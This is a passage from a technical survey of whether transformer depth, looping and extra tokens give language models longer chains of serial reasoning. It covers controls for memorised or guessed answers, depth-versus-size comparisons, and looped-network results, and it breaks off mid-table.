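The proven lower bounds are even further from practice. Chen and colleagues' result applies only if H × d × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head, p the number of bits per number, n the prompt length and L the number of layers. For a two-layer network with a total width (H × d) of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The earlier paper *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot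 reliably compose two functions when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. This theorem doesn't explain why language models already make mistakes on much smaller composition problems.

### Candidate tasks

Some researchers claim without proof that their tests require linear depth. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, describes short programs whose instructions change stored numbers or jump ahead if a number is zero. Whether an instruction runs depends on the results of earlier ones, so he argues that the number of sequential steps must grow in proportion to the program's length.

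This isn't true if the stored numbers have only a few possible values. Suppose a program has 100 instructions and three stored numbers from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations of an instruction and stored values, and each leads to exactly one next combination. A network with enough room could work out all these links at once and then repeatedly double the number of steps each link covers, which takes about seven rounds. This shortcut fails if the numbers can grow without limit, but that doesn't prove that no other shortcut exists.

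Keiblinger also tests models on tracking a position in a maze, which a finite automaton can do if the maze has a fixed size. On both tasks, a one-layer LSTM handled much longer chains than transformers did. This fits his argument, but LSTMs also beat transformers on long parity sequences, and required depth cannot explain that result.

The last column of the table gives the strongest conclusion that success would support, assuming that accuracy stays high as the inputs grow, the network's width stays modest, and tests have ruled out memorised answers and guessing.

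| Task | Apparent steps | Best known depth | Lower bound | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of T bits | T | 1 layer | None beyond one layer | A single round of counting |
| Permutations of five objects, T inputs | T − 1 | Order log T | Conditional: no fixed depth | Depth that grows with T, possibly only as log T |
| Pointer chasing, k hops | k | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers | Conditional: order log k | About log k rounds, not k |
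| Connectivity of n points | Up to n − 1 links | 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, with n³ extra tokens | Conditional: no fixed depth | Depth that grows with n, possibly only as log n |
| Composition of L tables in reverse order | L | L + 1 layers | Proved: L layers fail at small width, for extremely long prompts | Nearly one layer per table, if the bound holds at realistic sizes |
| Rule 110, N steps | N | Order N / log N, using lookup tables | Conditional: more than polylogarithmic | A long chain on hard instances, but not necessarily N steps |
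| Programs with forward jumps, n instructions | n | Order log n if stored numbers have few values, otherwise n | Argued, not proved | Little about depth until someone proves a bound |

For P-complete problems, the network also has to succeed on hard instances, because some instances are easy. For example, a Rule 110 row with every cell off stays that way forever, so a network could predict row 1,000 without simulating any steps.

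## Could the network have memorised or guessed the answer?

Even a task with no parallel shortcut says little about depth if the network already knows the answer or can guess it. Consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended method takes two hops, from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. A network could also reach the right answer in four other ways:

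- The training text contained the whole question with its answer. If it came from the test itself, researchers call this contamination.
- Johansson and the United States often appear together in the training text, because she is an American actor. The network can associate the two without finding the year.
- The words "hosted the Summer Olympics" predict the answer by themselves, because the United States has hosted the Games more often than any other country.
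- Only about 20 countries have ever hosted the Summer Games, so even a random guess is sometimes right.

Each of these routes calls for its own control, and a test that blocks one may leave the others open.

### The guessing baseline

A model's score means little unless we know what score guessing would get. Curth and colleagues test language models on short stories that state a chain of family relations. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete the sentence "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one of 14 words: mother, father, grandmother, grandfather, daughter, son, granddaughter, grandson, sister, brother, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew.

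If all 14 answers are equally common, a random guess is right 1 time in 14, or 7% of the time. But seven of the words refer to women and seven to men, so a model that uses Elizabeth's gender to rule out half the list can guess right 1 time in 7, or 14% of the time, without following any family links. Replacing the names with labels such as "Person3" doesn't remove this cue, because the word "sister" still indicates her gender.

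Counting generations helps a guesser even more. A father or an uncle is one generation up, a son or a nephew is one generation down, and a brother is in the same generation. A model can add up these changes in any order, so it doesn't need to follow the chain. If the answer is a man, the total is enough to identify a grandfather, brother or grandson, and otherwise leaves two options. If the model guessed at random between those two, it would score (3 + 4 × ½)/7, or 71%.

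The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a model solves a share c of the questions and guesses on the rest with a success rate of g. Its accuracy is a = c + (1 − c)g, which gives

c = (a − g)/(1 − g).

A model that scores 75% would have solved 73% of the questions if it guesses at random on the rest, 71% if its guesses always have the right gender, and only 13% if they also have the right number of generations.

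Small test sets also make the scores less certain. Curth and colleagues use 100 stories for each chain length. With so few stories, a model that guesses from the gender alone would usually score between about 7% and 21%, so a score of 20% would be weak evidence that a model can do more than guess this way.

The baseline also depends on the wording of each question. Some of the stories contain only brothers and sisters, so gender alone gives the right answer however long the chain is. When the prompt lists the candidates, a model can guess one of them. *Physics of Language Models* used three people in its two-hop test because, with two, guessing between the birth years would have been right half the time.

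### Filtering questions about real facts

Researchers rarely control what text about real people and places the network was trained on, but they can choose which questions to ask. They can search the training text for documents that mention both the first item and the answer, such as Johansson and the United States, and drop the question if they find any. They can also delete Johansson's name from the question and drop it if the network still gives the same answer.

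The next step is to ask about each hop separately: when was Johansson born, and which country hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984? A model that doesn't know one of these facts cannot show whether it can combine them. The useful measure is therefore

composition rate = (questions with both hops and the combined answer right) / (questions with both hops right).

Suppose a model knows both facts needed for 600 of 1,000 questions and answers 150 of those 600 correctly. Its composition rate is 25%, and the remaining 75% is called the compositionality gap. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found a considerable gap that did not shrink as models grew. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* later found signs that the gap might be shrinking with scale, but its tests used real-world facts, so larger models may have memorised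 more of the answers.

A filter can miss memorised answers if its search is incomplete. Companies seldom publish their training text, so researchers often have to search public collections that may differ from it. A search for two names also misses text that uses nicknames or translations. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* concludes from earlier work that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of the success on real-world two-hop questions without chain of thought. It adds that filtering text on this scale is too difficult to support strong conclusions.

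Researchers who write the training data can count exactly how often a question's first item and its answer appear together in it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) did this for two-hop questions held out of training. For 528 of the 6,133 questions, the two appeared together in a single training fact. Association alone could therefore explain at most 8.6% accuracy. The true figure is probably lower, because the first item may appear in several facts, and the model would still have to choose among the items linked to it.

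### Invented facts

To rule out answers memorised in earlier training, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* created 693 pairs of invented facts, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It then trained four language models, including GPT-4o, on all the individual facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine facts. The other 243 pairs served as the test.

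The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without chain of thought, they did no better than chance on the 243 test questions. For two of the models, the correct answers were no more probable than answers taken at random from other test questions.

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts of a pair appeared in the same training document. But as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* points out, a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to associate them directly. Invented facts were supposed to prevent this. Success here is therefore weak evidence that the model does two lookups in sequence.

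Combining invented and real facts gave stronger evidence. Llama 3 8B learned invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then had to answer questions such as when that person's favourite language first appeared. The person and the date had never appeared in the same text. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought. If knowing one fact is unrelated to knowing the other, the model knew both for about 64% of the questions, so its composition rate was at most about 31%.

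This result rules out a memorised link between the person and the answer, but some of the 20% may still come from guessing. The questions covered many attributes, some easier to guess than others. For example, a programming language's paradigm has far fewer plausible values than its release year. The comparison with random answers in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* allows for guessing on average. A separate baseline for each attribute would show whether the easy ones account for most of the success.

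When *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* put the invented facts in the prompt instead, it listed the facts about 11 couples in random order and asked about one of them. A model that picked a city from the prompt at random would be right about 9% of the time, so only accuracy above 9% suggests that the model did more than guess.

Software can generate any number of such questions, at any length. *DecompSR* (2025) contains questions about the relative positions of objects, with chains of 1 to 100 hops and 100,000 questions for each of 13 chain lengths. Some versions shuffle the statements so that a model cannot rely on their order. The paper also plots accuracy against the guess rate.

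But generated questions often contain regularities that the designer did not intend. The program behind the family stories reuses the same family trees, so a model could learn that two particular names belong to a father and son. Curth and colleagues prevented this by numbering the people and shuffling the numbers. They could not prevent stories with 11 to 15 links from containing a higher share of brothers and sisters, because the trees have only three generations. Adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a 15-link story may contain far fewer than 15 steps that affect the answer.

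### Combinations held out of training

Another control is to train a network on single facts and some of their combinations, then test it on combinations it has not seen. Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. They formed two-hop facts from 38,000 of these, then trained the network on all 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 of the two-hop facts. All the links were random, so there was no pattern to help the network guess the answers.

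Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer that reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had never scored above 9.2% on unseen combinations of the 38,000 facts. They kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. An experiment that compared deep and shallow networks after 14,000 steps would mostly have compared how well they memorise.

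Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each method has to store. Memorising everything means storing all 314,000 facts, while combining facts requires at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts, one for each hop, or 80,000 in total. The network learns the memorising method first, but training also penalises large parameters, which gradually favours the method that stores less. The saving grows with the number of two-hop facts per single fact. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact instead of about 7, the network scored 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

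However, the network scored zero on combinations of the 2,000 facts that Wang and colleagues had set aside, even after two million training steps. It had learned each of these facts singly but had never seen any of them in a combination. Later work, including *DiscoLoop* (2026), uses the same two-part test. Success on the first part shows that a network can combine facts it has practised combining, but only the second part shows whether it can do the same with any fact it knows.

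Networks trained on natural language show the same pattern. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. The models could answer new questions of this kind about people who had appeared in combined facts during training, but not about anyone else, even though they answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training data, and none helped with people absent from those facts.

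Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the second hop causes the failure. They repeated the experiment by Wang and colleagues and added questions that join one practised fact to one unpractised fact. The network made clear progress when only the first hop was unpractised, but stayed near chance when the second was.

A stricter design leaves every combination of facts out of training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) trains a network only on single facts and on statements that map each linking entity to itself. The network never sees a two-hop question with its answer, so it cannot have memorised the answer to one.

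Testing a network on combinations held out of training rules out stored answers to those exact questions, but the network could still use cues. Curth and colleagues also tested models on combinations of relations that were absent from training, and a model could still use gender as a cue in the new stories. A late jump in accuracy, known as grokking, doesn't identify the network's method either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network that has grokked does not necessarily find the linking entity and then use it to look up the second fact, and that a network may learn to do this without grokking.

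### Altered facts and intermediate answers

Changing one fact in a question can show whether the model's answer depends on that fact. Suppose the prompt includes the assumption that Johansson was born in 1992. The answer should change to Spain, which hosted the Games that year. A model that merely associates Johansson with the United States would still answer "the United States". But a model that can combine facts might also give that answer, if it relies on the birth year it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

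The family stories avoid this conflict because the model has no earlier knowledge of the people in them. Curth and colleagues took stories with only sibling relations and replaced one relation with another of the same gender, for example "brother" with "father", which changed the correct answer from "brother" to "uncle". Both versions have the same gender cue, so a model that relies only on gender cannot tell them apart.

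Such a change shows that the answer depends on the altered relation, but not that the model followed the links in order. A model that counts generations would also change its answer when a father replaces a brother. Curth and colleagues also kept only the stories in which the model changed its answer, whether or not either answer was right. This suited their aim of tracing information inside the network, but these stories cannot be used to measure how often altering a relation changes a model's answer.

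Researchers can also score the intermediate answer. *AlignSAE* (2025) trains a model to write the linking entity and then the final answer, which for the Olympics question would be "1984; United States". A wrong year followed by the right country would suggest a shortcut. A correct year is weaker evidence against one, because the model may have written it and still taken the country from memory.

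If the network writes out the intermediate answer, it is using a short chain of thought, so a correct final answer doesn't show that it can do both lookups in one pass. Asking for the year in a separate prompt avoids this problem, but shows only that the network can produce the year, not that it used the year to reach the final answer.

### When a memory failure looks like a lack of depth

Strict controls can cause the opposite error. A filter that removes every question whose first item and answer appear together will remove most questions about famous people. The remaining questions are often about obscure facts, which models recall less reliably. If a model can recall 90% of common facts, it can recall both facts in about 81% of common pairs. If it can recall only 40% of obscure facts, the share falls to 16%. Even a model that combined facts perfectly would fail 84% of these questions,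 and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had too few layers.

The composition rate corrects for facts that the model can't recall at all, but not for facts that it can recall only in some situations. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the network looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Facts that had never served as a second hop in training were missing from the upper layers, so the network could answer a direct question about such a fact but couldn't retrieve it as the second hop of a two-hop question.

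Zhang and colleagues showed that this failure did not come from a lack of depth. When they gave the upper layers extra training on the single facts, without any two-hop questions, the network got much better at the combinations it had failed. They also trained a looped version in which the top four layers shared their parameters with the bottom four, so a fact stored in these layers was available for either hop. This network succeeded on every type of held-out combination, although it was still eight layers deep and had fewer parameters for storing facts.

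The same remedy may not work for large language models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and higher layers on the second facts, so that the model stored them in the right order, but it still could not combine them. If facts landed in random layers and their order were the only obstacle, about half the pairs would already be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50% rather than at chance. The paper suggests another cause. The model learns to represent Hay in a form suited to writing her name, and the later layers may not be able to use that form to look up her birthplace.

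A model doesn't need to recall facts that are in the prompt. However, comparing its performance with and without those facts in the prompt doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because recall may take several layers. A model that succeeds only with the facts in the prompt may not have stored them in a usable form, or it may have too few layers to recall two facts in a row.

A model can also fail because of the test's format. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered only about 10% of the ten-link family stories correctly, no better than guessing. But its top prediction was often a blank line of underscores instead of a family word, and at some middle layers the right answer had ranked first in up to half the stories. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because they did not use a chat format. *Physics of Language Models* checked for such problems by trying other wordings,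 answer formats and types of two-hop question, and its models still failed.

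## Is a deeper network better because it is deeper or because it is bigger?

Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of 132 open models, predicting each score from the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the width of the feed-forward parts. Depth was a significant predictor (p < 0.0001), and this held when they rescaled the variables or grouped the models by family. They conclude that "making models deeper does make them better".

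The regression cannot establish that a deeper network is better because it is deeper, since it does not separate depth from size. At a width of 4,096, a standard layer has about 200 million parameters, so ten extra layers add 2 billion. Csordás and colleagues left the total number of parameters out of the regression because that number is highly correlated with the other variables. The effect they attribute to depth therefore includes the effect of the parameters and computation that each layer adds.

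The regression also has no variable for the amount or quality of the training text. A company that can afford a very deep model can usually afford more and better data too. The low p-value means the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but finding its cause requires matched comparisons.

### No comparison holds everything equal

In a standard layer of width d, the attention part has about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward part about 8d². A network with L layers therefore has about 12 × L × d² parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back.

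By this formula, a network with 24 layers of width 1,024 and one with 6 layers of width 2,048 both have about 302 million parameters. But they differ in other ways besides depth. The deeper network's residual stream has half as much room for intermediate results. The deeper network also uses twice as much computation to compare tokens with one another, because that computation grows with L × d. A common estimate of the total computation per token is 2N + 2Lnd operations, where N is the number of parameters and n is the length of the text in tokens. By this estimate, the deeper network needs 8% more computation per token for a text of 2,048 tokens and 57% more for one of 32,768.

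Looping adds depth without making the layers narrower. If the 6-layer network runs its layers four times, it reaches a depth of 24 with the same width and the same 302 million parameters, but it does four times as much computation. An ordinary network with 24 layers of width 2,048 does the same amount of computation but has 1.2 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Example | Held equal | What differs |
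|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper and narrower | 24 layers of width 1,024 and 6 of width 2,048 | Parameters and, for short texts, most of the computation | Depth, width, attention cost, running time |
| Deeper with smaller feed-forward parts | 24 and 12 layers, both of width 1,024 | Parameters, width of the residual stream | Depth, feed-forward width, number of attention parts, running time |
| Looped and unlooped, equal parameters | 6 layers run four times and 6 run once | Parameters, width | Depth, computation per token |
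| Looped and unlooped, equal depth | 6 layers run four times and 24 run once | Depth, width, computation per token | Parameters |
| Equal training budget | 6 layers run four times and 6 run once, with the unlooped network trained on about four times as much text | Total training computation, parameters | Depth, computation per token, amount of training text |

No row isolates depth. Adding layers means adding parameters, shrinking the layers or reusing them, and each of these changes something else.

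### Deeper networks with the same number of parameters

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, built three families of networks, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they made the feed-forward parts smaller to offset the parameters added by extra layers, and kept the width of the residual stream and the size of each attention part the same.

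A network with feed-forward width f has 2dL(2d + f) parameters. The 24-layer network of width 1,024 above has f = 4,096. At the same width and parameter count, f is 10,240 with 12 layers and 1,024 with 48 layers. With 72 layers, no parameters remain for the feed-forward parts.

Petty and colleagues trained every network on about 131 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each one further on four tasks that test whether it can combine familiar words and sentence structures in new ways. For example, a network might have to interpret a sentence in which "hedgehog" is the object, after seeing the word only as a subject.

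Deeper networks predicted text better until their feed-forward parts became narrower than the residual stream, after which performance declined. Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. In the largest family, the one-layer network had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) 1.99 times that of the best network, which had 24 layers. The best networks in the two smaller families had 5 and 12 layers.

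Deeper networks also did better on the new combinations, but accuracy levelled off after 4 to 6 layers on one task and 2 to 4 on two others. Petty and colleagues report that depth helps with compositional generalization, with rapidly diminishing returns, but Csordás and colleagues cite this study as finding that depth does not help.

A deeper network might do better on these tasks only because it is a better language model in general. Petty and colleagues tested this using copies of the deeper networks saved earlier in training, when their perplexity matched that of a fully trained shallower network. After training on the tasks, the deeper networks still did better, up to six layers. They also did better than shallower networks with equal loss on the familiar kinds of sentence. The published results for both checks come from a single training run per network.

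The total number of parameters therefore cannot explain the advantage. But each layer has its own attention part, so a 24-layer network has 24 times as many attention parameters as a one-layer network in the same family. On the two tasks that translate sentences into logical form, depth helped mainly with familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest networks failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, even though a longer chain of steps would seem most useful on these.

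### How much is a loop worth?

Looped networks allow the opposite experiment, which keeps the available depth fixed and varies the number of parameters. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis compare four designs with an available depth of 20 layers. One is an ordinary network with 20 different layers. The other three have two layers at the start and two at the end that run once, and a looped block in between that provides the other 16 layers of depth. The block has 8 layers that run twice, 4 that run four times or 2 that run eight times.

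At the same width, all four designs do almost the same amount of computation per token, since looping adds at most 7%. But the looped networks have about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as the ordinary one. If depth and computation were all that mattered, the four designs would perform equally well.

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 networks, 29 of each design, with six training budgets, the largest 46 times the smallest. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

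L = E + A(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

L is the loss, which measures how poorly a network predicts new text, and E is the part of the loss that no network can remove. N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_rec the number inside it, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The exponent φ measures how much looping a block helps. If φ is 1, running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks, and if φ is 0, the repetitions add nothing. The best fit was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53), and experiments that added depths of 18 and 24 layers gave 0.47.

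Consider a network of width 640 that runs its block four times:

- Each layer has 12 × 640² parameters, or about 4.9 million.
- The four layers outside the loop have 19.7 million parameters in total.
- The four layers inside it have 20.5 million, including a small part that feeds the original input back into each loop.
- Running the block four times multiplies its contribution by 4^0.46, or about 1.89, which gives 38.7 million.

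The looped network has about 40 million parameters but predicts text as well as an ordinary network with about 58 million. An ordinary network of the same width and depth has 98 million and takes almost the same computation per token. Looping therefore makes up for about 18 million of the 58 million missing parameters, or about a third.

The looped network and the ordinary network with 58 million parameters both have 20 layers, so extra depth does not explain this gain. The ordinary network's layers are each about 493 wide, and the looped network matches its performance with fewer parameters by using wider layers and more computation. The experiment therefore measures how much sharing parameters between layers hurts performance at a fixed depth, not the value of an additional step.

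In larger networks, the design with four loops still had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary design at each of the six budgets, when each design used its best width. Schwethelm and colleagues then trained one network of each kind with about 20 times the largest of these budgets, and the looped network's loss was 0.061 higher.

### Why the exponent can change

The value of 0.46 depends on how the loops are built and trained. Training normally works backward through all the loops to calculate how each parameter should change, but a common method called truncated backpropagation saves computation by working backward through only some of them. Schwethelm and colleagues used only the last half of the loops, which saved about 30% of the training computation per token and let them train on more text. The looped networks' loss fell, but φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38. (It started at 0.45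 rather than 0.46 because this comparison used only the four smaller budgets.) The networks improved because they saw more text, even though each loop became less useful.

Hyperconnections also lowered the loss, but raised φ to 0.65. They use two parallel residual streams to carry information from one loop to the next, and the network learns how to mix them. The network in the example above would perform like an ordinary one with about 68 million parameters, compared with 54 million under truncated backpropagation. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary networks did not have hyperconnections, which might have improved them too.

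A higher exponent doesn't mean that a network reasons in more steps. The exponent comes from the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens probably don't require a long chain of reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a better network raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022. The difference between the four-loop and ordinary networks is more than 20 times as large, so it could easily hide a substantial gain in reasoning.

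Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted the formula to the loss on test questions. The exponent was 0.58 for questions about stored facts and 0.71 for questions about a passage in the prompt. They could not fit an exponent for mathematical word problems or simple reasoning puzzles, because the differences between designs were no larger than the variation between training runs. They describe the relationship between φ and reasoning as unresolved.

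### Layers that average out errors

Extra layers can improve predictions without building on each other's results. If several people independently estimate the length of a room, the average is usually more accurate than a single estimate. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers in language models improve predictions in a similar way, by averaging.

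Suppose ℓ layers each estimate the same correction, and the residual stream adds up their estimates, each scaled by 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves this extra loss, even though no layer needs another's estimate as input.

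To test this, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues used about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study the effect of scale. They fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training text. The depth term shrank as 1/ℓ^(1.2 ± 0.3), which is consistent with 1/ℓ.

They also examined how the vectors change from layer to layer in the Pythia family of language models. In the middle layers of a 410-million-parameter model, 99.6% of tokens underwent a series of small changes of similar size. In deeper models, each change was smaller. Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, as we would expect if the layers made independent corrections.

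Another possibility is that each layer moves the vector a little further along a smooth path. A deeper network would then follow the path more accurately, but its layers would have to work in order. To tell these possibilities apart, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers were identical, which produces a smooth path, the exponent eventually rose to about 3. When the 128 layers were random and independent, it stayed near 1, as in the language models.

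But this evidence does not rule out a smooth path. When the network being imitated made very confident predictions, a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1, because the small networks had not finished learning. The same could happen in a language model whose training stops early.

The relationship between loss and depth may also have other causes. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) finds nearly the same relationship in an attention model and attributes it to a nonlinearity in attention. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained their small networks without attention, and they acknowledge that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

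A network whose layers average out errors could also contain a short serial chain. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the name of the landmark, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. The important states fell into two groups of layers. The earlier group seemed to recall information about the landmark, and the later group seemed to extract the city. If the layers within each group only average out errors, the used depth is closer to two steps than to the number of layers, and adding layers would enlarge the groups without lengthening the chain.

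This possibility complicates the results for networks with equal parameters, because we would expect deeper networks to have an advantage even if their layers only average. Suppose the extra loss is a/d + b/ℓ, where d is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and a and b are constants. With the total number of parameters fixed, doubling the number of layers halves the second term but makes the network narrower, which raises the first by about 41%. Extra layers therefore help a shallow network a great deal, then help less and eventually do harm. Petty and colleagues found the same general pattern, although they narrowed the feed-forward parts instead of the residual stream.

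### Gains from the training recipe

A network built to take more steps may also be trained in a new way. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore lab Sapient. It attracted attention in 2025 with a reported score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. HRM has two looped modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. An outer loop repeatedly feeds the network's output back in to refine its answer.

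ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) measured a score of 32% for HRM on hidden puzzles. When HRM's two modules were replaced with an ordinary transformer of the same size and everything else was kept the same, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. HRM uses more computation than the transformer, which might explain part of the remaining difference.

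The outer loop had a larger effect. Raising the maximum number of loops in training from one to two improved the score by 13 points, and eight loops doubled the one-loop score. The extra loops helped more through training than by giving the network more serial steps per answer. ARC Prize took a network trained with up to 16 loops and let it run only one loop per answer. It scored over 15 points higher than a network that used one loop both in training and per answer. Both networks took the same number of steps to answer, so the difference must come from what the first network learned in training. Letting that network run more loops per answer added fewer points than this.

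Much of the score also depended on which puzzles the network had trained on. HRM's training data included the test puzzles' example grids, though not the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained it on only those puzzles, without the other 560 in the original training set, it still scored 31%. ARC Prize interprets this to mean that training stores a program for each puzzle in the network's parameters. The network would then do much of the work of finding the rule during training, before it starts on the test grid.

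HRM receives the new grid and an identification code for the puzzle, but not the example grids, so it can solve only puzzles it has trained on. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines a related looped network that also relies on such codes. That network's accuracy fell to zero when the correct code was replaced with a blank or random one. A majority vote over 1,000 attempts scored 10.75 points higher than a single attempt. The attempts can all run in parallel, so this gain is not evidence about serial depth.

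*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that other ablation studies also found that the two-module design is not the main source of HRM's performance. In the same paper, several changes to HRM together raise its accuracy on a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. A low score under one recipe may therefore be due more to that recipe than to the limits of the design.

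### Reasoning improves more than recall

The best evidence that repeated steps are useful in themselves comes from tasks that require little stored knowledge. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared looped networks with ordinary networks that had either the same number of parameters or the same depth. They trained the networks on adding three-digit numbers, pointer chasing, and arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. The table shows accuracy in percent.

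| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Ordinary network of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| Pointer chasing, 32 hops | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| Arithmetic problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

The looped networks had the same number of parameters as the single layer, so parameter count cannot explain their advantage. They also nearly matched ordinary networks with 6 to 12 times as many parameters. Random guessing would score at least 25% on pointer chasing and 14% on the arithmetic problems.

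Averaging is also an unlikely explanation, because a single layer almost never added the numbers correctly, and repeating it would tend to repeat its errors instead of cancelling them. But the looped networks did 6 to 12 times as much computation as the single layer. Testing whether this computation has to be serial would require another control, such as a single layer wide enough to match the total computation of the loops.

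Even if the steps must be serial, the results don't show that the networks used one step per number or hop. Six layers handled 32 hops, which is possible because a network can double the distance covered in each round. The arithmetic problems have a dependency depth of at most four.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The largest had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. The looped models had 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers and ran them enough times to reach a depth of 24. For each of these, there was also an ordinary model that ran the same number of layers once. Saunshi and colleagues then measured how much of the gap between the shallow and the 24-layer model the looped model closed, that is,

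(looped score − shallow score) / (24-layer score − shallow score).

If the three models scored 20%, 28% and 30%, for example, looping would have closed 80% of the gap.

The looped models were worse than the 24-layer model at predicting text, but they came much closer to it on reasoning tasks than on recalling facts, and sometimes did better on reasoning. We would expect this if recall depends mostly on the number of parameters and reasoning depends more on repeated computation. It is hard to explain if extra layers help only by adding room to store facts.

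However, sharing parameters may itself help with reasoning, regardless of the number of steps. In the two-hop experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a looped network could use a fact for either hop because both halves of the network shared parameters. Saunshi and colleagues found a similar effect without loops when they trained ordinary models with a penalty that encouraged layers to be similar. The penalty added no layers, but the models showed some of the same advantage in reasoning without getting worse at predicting text.

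The results from Schwethelm and colleagues partly agree with those from Saunshi and colleagues. In the pair of networks trained with the largest budget, the four-loop network's loss was higher than the ordinary network's by 0.081 on stored facts, 0.050 on reading comprehension and 0.028 on mathematical word problems, and lower by 0.005 on simple reasoning puzzles. The order of the tasks fits Saunshi and colleagues' findings, but each network was trained only once, and in the smaller experiments the differences on mathematics and reasoning were too small to distinguish from chance.

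## Do extra tokens before the answer add steps or only room?

Looping gives a network more steps without adding parameters. Processing extra tokens between the question and the answer can do the same. These tokens can be written words, meaningless symbols such as dots, or latent thoughts, which are positions that hold a vector instead of a word. All of them add computation, but only some lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps.

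### The longest path

In a transformer, information can move from one token position to a later one, but each move also takes it up a layer. A path through a 12-layer network therefore crosses at most 12 layers, however many positions it visits.

Suppose we put six dots between the question and the answer. The dots are fixed in advance, so a 12-layer network can process them at the same time as the question. Each dot goes through all 12 layers, which adds 72 layer computations. But no dot starts from the final output of another, so the longest path is still 12 layers.

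Feedback lengthens the longest path. If the last layer's vector at one position becomes the first layer's input at the next, a path can pass through all 12 layers at the first position and then all 12 again at the next. The question takes 12 layers and each of the six latent thoughts takes another 12, for a total of 84. In general, a network with L layers and K latent thoughts has a longest path of L × (K + 1) layers with feedback and L without it.

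| Six extra positions in a 12-layer network | Added layer computations | Longest path | Returned to the first layer |
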